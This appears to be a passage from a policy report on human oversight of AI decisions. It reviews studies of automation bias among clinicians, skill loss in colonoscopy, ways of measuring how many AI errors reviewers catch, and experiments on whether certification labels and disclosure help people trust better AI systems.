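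People do much better in some settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI made 120 errors in 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), none of them planted. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the wrong answer in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm. This one-in-ten rate is far better than the mammogram result. The difference probably depends partly on the kind of error, since radiologists can check a suggestion against the mammogram just as pathologists can check one against the slide. Some of the lung samples may also have been so hard that the pathologist would have been wrong anyway, and such readings would not count as harm from the AI.

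Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation bias in about 7% of cases. It did not find that time pressure made the bias more frequent, but it could easily have missed such an effect because there were few cases of bias. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors larger.

### Explanations, warnings and the order of work

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased AI recommendations in a study of clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues. Such explanations are meant to help reviewers spot bad reasoning.

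Citations have a similar drawback. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they judged that a cited source supported the chatbot's answer, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the chatbot was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer 35% of the time if they judged that a source supported the chatbot's answer, and 92% of the time otherwise.

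A convincing source therefore adds 43 points when the AI is right and subtracts 57 when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right in more than 57% of these disagreements. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so part of the pattern may be that people who already find an answer persuasive also think its sources support it.

Warnings about particular answers have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 72 doctors trained in AI. Three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 again contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw a note on the chatbot's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of its recommendation with a red, amber or green light. Three AI models from different families supplied the ratings. The doctors who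 saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging but may not carry over fully to real errors. The researchers had altered the chatbot's answers, and other models can probably spot such alterations quite easily. When a chatbot makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and show a green light.

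Reviewers could also be required to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but wrong suggestions influenced them more when they appeared early. However, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Answering first also takes away much of the time the AI was supposed to save, which may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but hardly for thousands of routine prescription renewals.

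Employers could instead have senior staff do the reviewing. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated breast imaging study of 20 trainee radiologists, those at the higher level of training had about a tenth of the odds of making an AI-induced error. The sample was small and the cases were written descriptions, not images. The result still agrees with the mammogram experiment, and it is a reason to worry when employers give the checking to their most junior staff.

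### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Seniority protects less if experienced people lose the ability to work without the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested for this loss of skill at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the date of an examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

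The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the drop, it weakened the skills of experienced doctors within a few months.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole drop in adenoma detection. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial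 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission.

Two other results also point away from a simple loss of skill. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the second period, still below the 28.4% they found before the software was introduced. Something other than working unaided may have lowered detection both with and without the software. The drop was concentrated among the women, five of the 19 doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. A group that starts unusually high often falls back towards the average even without a real change in skill.

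The study is therefore useful as a warning but not as a measurement. It matters for staged approval because reviewers whose ability a regulator checks at the first gate may be less able by the third.

### Why rare errors get through

Even a competent reviewer gets little practice at catching errors when the AI system is accurate. Suppose one in every 200 AI decisions is wrong and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. At 50 cases a day, the reviewer receives a wrong decision every four working days on average and misses one every eight, so about 31 wrong decisions take effect in a year of 250 working days.

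Suppose the reviewer also objects to 1% of the sound decisions. In 200 cases, the reviewer will make about two mistaken objections and catch half an error on average, so about four out of five objections will be wrong. A reviewer who learns this will reasonably object less often, and will then catch fewer errors.

The concordance rate hardly registers any of this. The table shows 10,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, for reviewers who never object to a sound one:

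| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Bad decisions that take effect | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100% |
| Half | 25 | 99.75% |
| Nine in ten | 5 | 99.55% |

A gate of 250 cases has a 29% chance of containing no errors. A careful reviewer and one who reads nothing would then produce identical records.

### Oversight rules as false security

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, argues that such policies can do harm. It surveys 41 of them and argues that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require, yet the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Some call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. An agency can then adopt a dubious tool, point to the official who signs off on its decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The Tempe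 crash fits this pattern, since Arizona prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber.

A reviewer who catches half of an algorithm's errors halves the harm if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. But review can increase harm if the agency adopts the algorithm only because someone will be checking it. Suppose human officials made one bad decision in 500 and the algorithm makes one in 200. After the reviewer catches half of those, one decision in 400 is still bad, which is worse than before. Whether Green is right about a particular rule therefore depends on what the agency would have done without it.

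Another reply to Green is that reviewers can also hear appeals, explain decisions or shut a system down. His argument does not rule this out, but a policy that relies on reviewers for those tasks should not also count them as a safeguard against wrong outputs. The lung pathology trial is a better reply because it shows that specialists can resist most wrong suggestions in some tasks, so Green's evidence does not justify assuming that oversight always fails.

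Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before adoption. He would not simply remove the human, and he sees promise in having people make their own judgement first. Training also cannot remove time pressure. Overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Hindi (2025) reported in *Green*.

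### What a training requirement would have to measure

Showing that oversight works requires measuring the share of AI errors that operators catch, but errors in ordinary work are too rare to measure this quickly. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors. If the AI makes one error in every 200 cases, a clinic handling 50 cases per working day would need 19,200 cases, or about a year and a half, to collect that many. If the clinic added one fake case with a known error for every 19 ordinary cases, it would have enough errors in under eight weeks. Airport security already does something similar, using software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

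A test that plants errors in reviewers' work has to use errors that resemble the system's own mistakes, and staff must remove the fake cases before anyone acts on them. If the test plants an error every 20 cases but the system makes one every 200, reviewers will probably be more alert during the test than in normal work, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high. The test should also count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, since a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

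A company would need to compare trained with untrained reviewers to show that a course works. Distinguishing a catch rate of 65% from one of 50% takes about 170 planted errors in each group, and more if a few reviewers review most of them. The company would also need to repeat the test, in case skills fade.

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's rules for driverless cars require a test of whether overseers catch AI errors. The EU's training requirement for overseers is no substitute, since the doctors in Pakistan had also been trained. Utah's published pilot terms include no test of whether the reviewing physicians would notice a bad renewal. The FDA makes companies test their training for eye-screening software, but that training covers taking photographs, not checking diagnoses.

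Aviation comes closest to testing whether trained operators catch automation errors. Examiners set up emergencies in simulators to test pilots, and 737 MAX pilots have had to practise with a failed sensor since the aircraft returned to service. But simulator sessions cover only failures that somebody has already thought of, and pilots know that something is about to go wrong.

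## Whether certificates and disclosure lead people to trust the right systems

Pilots and reviewing doctors can watch an AI system at work, but patients, passengers and job applicants usually have only a certificate, a notice or a published figure to go on. Such information can raise trust in AI generally without helping anyone tell good systems from bad. Warranted trust, meaning reliance justified by a system's actual performance, requires people to tell them apart. A label that raised trust in every system equally would help people who had been avoiding a good system and harm people who had been right to avoid a bad one. Yet Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that researchers often measure trust with overall ratings that are not tied to evidence about performance.

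### What a certificate is worth

Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems for certification, 800 of them safe, and the regime certifies 760 (95%) of the safe ones. If it also certifies half of the 200 unsafe ones, 860 systems get a certificate and 88% of those are safe. If it certifies only a tenth of the unsafe ones, 780 get a certificate and 97% are safe. A user who sees only the label cannot tell which regime issued it, although a certified system is more than four times as likely to be unsafe under the laxer one.

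Bayes' rule gives the general form. The odds that a certified system is safe equal the odds before certification multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates. The odds here start at 4 to 1. The lax regime multiplies them by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the strict one by 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. The result therefore also depends on what developers submit:

| Share of unsafe systems the regime passes | Certified systems that are safe, if 80% of submissions are | Certified systems that are safe, if 50% of submissions are |
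|---|---|---|
| All (and all safe ones) | 80% | 50% |
| Half | 88% | 66% |
| One in ten | 97% | 90% |

Regulators rarely know what share of unsafe systems they approve, because they have no independent list of those that passed. They could estimate that share by having someone recheck a sample of past decisions, much as New York State's Comptroller rechecked the city's reviews of hiring-software audits.

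### Labels that raise trust, and labels that don't

Patients say that approval matters to them. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits with randomly varied features and chose one visit from each pair.

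| Feature of the visit | Rise in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist (same comparison) | 24.8 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

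Performance had the largest effect, which is encouraging but unsurprising, since the gap between a poor doctor and an excellent one is wide. But real patients seldom learn how a system performs. The local hospital's certificate had the smallest effect, even though that hospital is best placed to check whether the system works on its own patients. Respondents also saw the words "FDA approved" and may well have imagined a stricter review than most AI devices receive.

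Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients mock labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Mentioning regulatory approval raised the odds of a stronger intention to use the app by 73%, and high accuracy raised them by 59%. Information about how the company would manage safety problems had less influence. This is awkward for regulators who want to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for better monitoring afterwards, because good monitoring may not make patients much more willing to use a product.

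*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), an early study of general-purpose labels, also found a benefit. In the study, 302 people in Switzerland rated their trust in an AI from 0 to 100, then rated it again after being told that it had earned a "Digital Trust Label". Trust started at 66.7 for low-stakes uses such as music recommendations and 49.4 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis. It rose for both after people learned of the label, and more for the high-stakes uses. But no comparison group rated the AI twice without a label, so some people may have raised their score because they could tell that the researchers thought the label was important.

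Results from other seal experiments are weaker. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in a German online sample to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. Participants were given either an AI with no quality information, an AI certified by a well-known testing body, an AI whose developers had mathematically proved that it respected clients' risk preferences, or a human adviser. Trust in the three AI advisers was almost identical, at 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5. On average, people let the AI with the proof invest about €4,300 more than the AI with no quality information, but with groups of about 130 the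 true difference could be anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The website participants saw also warned that certification did not ensure that the AI worked correctly. Few real certificates carry such a warning, and it may have reduced the effect.

### Experiments in which the system's quality varied

None of these experiments can show whether labels direct trust to better systems, because the participants never used systems of different quality. *Certified But Imperfect* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It had 644 people use an AI to identify bacterial infestations, and varied both the AI's reliability and whether it had a certificate. Before using the AI, people trusted it more if it was certified (an average rating of 3.53, against 3.19 for an uncertified AI) and were less vigilant. After using it, they based their trust mainly on its reliability, and the certificate no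 longer had a direct effect. People felt more let down when a certified AI performed badly, and this lowered their trust. But a certificate made people more likely to follow an unreliable AI's advice when that advice was correct.

The researchers gave certificates to both good and bad systems, so the early boost in trust could not have been warranted. People corrected it with experience, but outside the laboratory, as in eye screening or hiring, they often never learn that a system was wrong. Experience can also mislead them. When Tausch and colleagues told people how their imaginary investment had turned out (a gain of 10% a year or a loss of 3%), the outcome affected trust far more than the seals had. But people also read that the result was partly due to the market, so they were judging the adviser partly on luck.

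In two other experiments, the information people received depended on the system's real quality. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 Americans read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could switch to it. The AI was right in one, two or three of five transcripts, and half of the participants learned its score first.

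| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: score hidden | Switched: score disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy: score hidden | Change: score disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When the score was hidden, people relied on all three AIs about equally. They expected about 60% accuracy whichever AI they had, so disclosure changed behaviour only where the AI was worse than that. Disclosure therefore did what a regulator would want, though not completely. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, yet people who knew their AI was only 20% accurate still switched to its guess in 14% of transcripts. A published benchmark score is also a weaker guide than the score disclosed here, because it covers other cases rather than the same transcripts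 people were judging.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested something closer to a certificate. They paid 330 people to judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, either alone or by handing the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw each system's accuracy score on an outside test, which all of the good systems and a third of the bad ones passed. In the earlier calculation, these would be pass rates of 100% and 33%.

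| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Effect of showing scores on the odds of choosing a bad system | Extra correct answers in ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | −91% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | −60% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | −55% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

People who saw the scores delegated about as many decisions to AI as people who did not, but they chose better systems. A study that measured only how often people used AI would have missed this benefit. The benefit shrank as bad systems became more common, partly because a high score was then weaker evidence that a system was good.

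Both experiments somewhat overstate how well disclosure would work in practice, because the figures were true and simple, participants earned money for correct answers, and Erlei and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a comprehension test.

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice Despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., quoted in Glessmer, 2025) found that people rated AI answers, particularly the accurate ones, as at least as good as doctors' answers, but put more trust in answers attributed to a doctor. Labelling an answer as the work of a doctor assisted by AI brought no significant improvement.

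### The penalty for admitting that AI was used

Some disclosures are about a person's use of AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less. According to Verdict, the paper's 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 people and covered tasks from office communication and data analysis to art. Rewording the disclosure, making it compulsory or telling people about the AI beforehand did not prevent the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, though still present, among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

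People who hide their use of AI lose more trust if somebody else exposes them than if they disclose it themselves, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. Still, a clinic or employer that expects nobody to find out has a reason to say nothing. Compulsory notices, such as the one Doctronic must give its patients in Utah, do not remove the loss of trust that comes with disclosure, but if enforced, they stop those who disclose from losing out to competitors who would otherwise stay silent.

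Lower trust is not always a bad result. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment with 40 news readers, trust fell only when a detailed notice described how journalists had used AI, but readers checked sources more after either a detailed or a one-line notice. More checking is good if the aim is careful use. With only 40 readers, the difference between the two notices' effects is uncertain.

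### What people say about trust and what they do

Surveys suggest that people want more regulation than they think they have. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

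That gap between use and trust is a reason for caution about other surveys. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. The question did not name a system, so it could not measure whether trust depended on a system's quality. Familiarity seems to matter a great deal, since 77% of the 211 patients who called themselves AI experts were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 49% of all patients.

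People also overestimate how much a certificate will influence them. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Todd and Seay in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. In Tausch and colleagues' own experiment, certification had no detectable effect on trust or on how much people invested. Stated trust predicted investment better, explaining 24% of the variation. That link is probably weaker in real life, because participants reported their trust and invested imaginary money in the same sitting.

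Good information also doesn't guarantee that people will use a good system. Erlei and colleagues gave one group of 30 people full information, so they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They still made 42% of the decisions themselves, which cost them nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. They may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted the system. In hiring, by contrast, the employer chooses the system, so an applicant's trust has almost no effect on whether it is used.

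### Why people skip labels or misread them

Some people skip the information. One of the 12 people whom Scharowski et al. interviewed said they often skipped such messages and called the criteria "blah blah blah". Another compared AI labels to those on organic food, where shoppers could not tell about 20 competing labels apart. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), another interview study, some people expected technical metrics to overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

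Misreading of labels may be the bigger problem. The Digital Trust Label that Scharowski et al. tested covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Its reliability criteria include keeping the service running, and interviewees noticed that the label gave no measure of the AI's accuracy. Some feared it could encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees thought the definition of "fair user interaction" matched their expectations. Online shoppers made a similar mistake in the 1990s. According to Tausch and colleagues, Houston and Taylor found that a web seal about a shop's business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of its products.

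Accuracy figures can also mislead patients. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025), one patient said she would probably not trust an AI that was less than 75% accurate. Others wanted to know what false positives and false negatives would mean for them, which is a better question. In the eye-screening program, for example, the share of referrals that are wrong depends on how common the disease is at the clinic, and patients can't work that out from a single accuracy figure.

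People may also fail to react to a bad disclosure. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, respondents liked an AI trained on data representative of the US population, but they were no less willing to choose one trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy people than one with no information about its training data. They may have assumed the worst when given no information, or they may not have seen why skewed data matters for diagnosing a rash on darker skin.

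### Who can use the information instead

Disclosure can still protect people who never read it if somebody else reads it for them. Researchers have the best record of doing this. New York's Comptroller, for example, relied on their collections of hiring audits. But researchers can only analyse what companies release. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers may be tempted to misrepresent their systems' performance, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. Developers commonly justify the limits by citing trade secrets, privacy and security.

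Journalists reach far more people, but their reporting depends on the quality of the measures available to them. They used California's disengagement counts to publish misleading rankings of driverless-car companies. They did better with Anthropic's risk report, because they could pass on METR's conclusions.

Insurers have money at stake and their own data. Swiss Re could judge Waymo's claims record because it had claims data on human drivers for comparison. This kind of check works when injured people notice the harm and file claims, so an insurer would learn much less about a biased hiring tool or a missed diagnosis.

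Buyers respond to credible ratings in other markets. Erlei and colleagues review studies in which diners moved to restaurants with better hygiene grades, and published ratings changed which health insurance plans people chose. Ratings also give sellers a reason to improve the score instead of the service. For example, report cards on health care providers led some providers to select their patients. AI systems are also harder to grade than restaurant hygiene.

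In theory, buyers need little help from regulators when honest disclosure costs little and anyone can verify it. The seller of the best product will disclose, and buyers will then assume that products without disclosures are worse. The next-best seller therefore gains by disclosing too, and so on until only the worst do not disclose. Economists call this unravelling. This process stalls when sellers can choose which benchmark to publish, or when there may be an innocent reason for not disclosing, as there may be for New York employers that have posted no audit.
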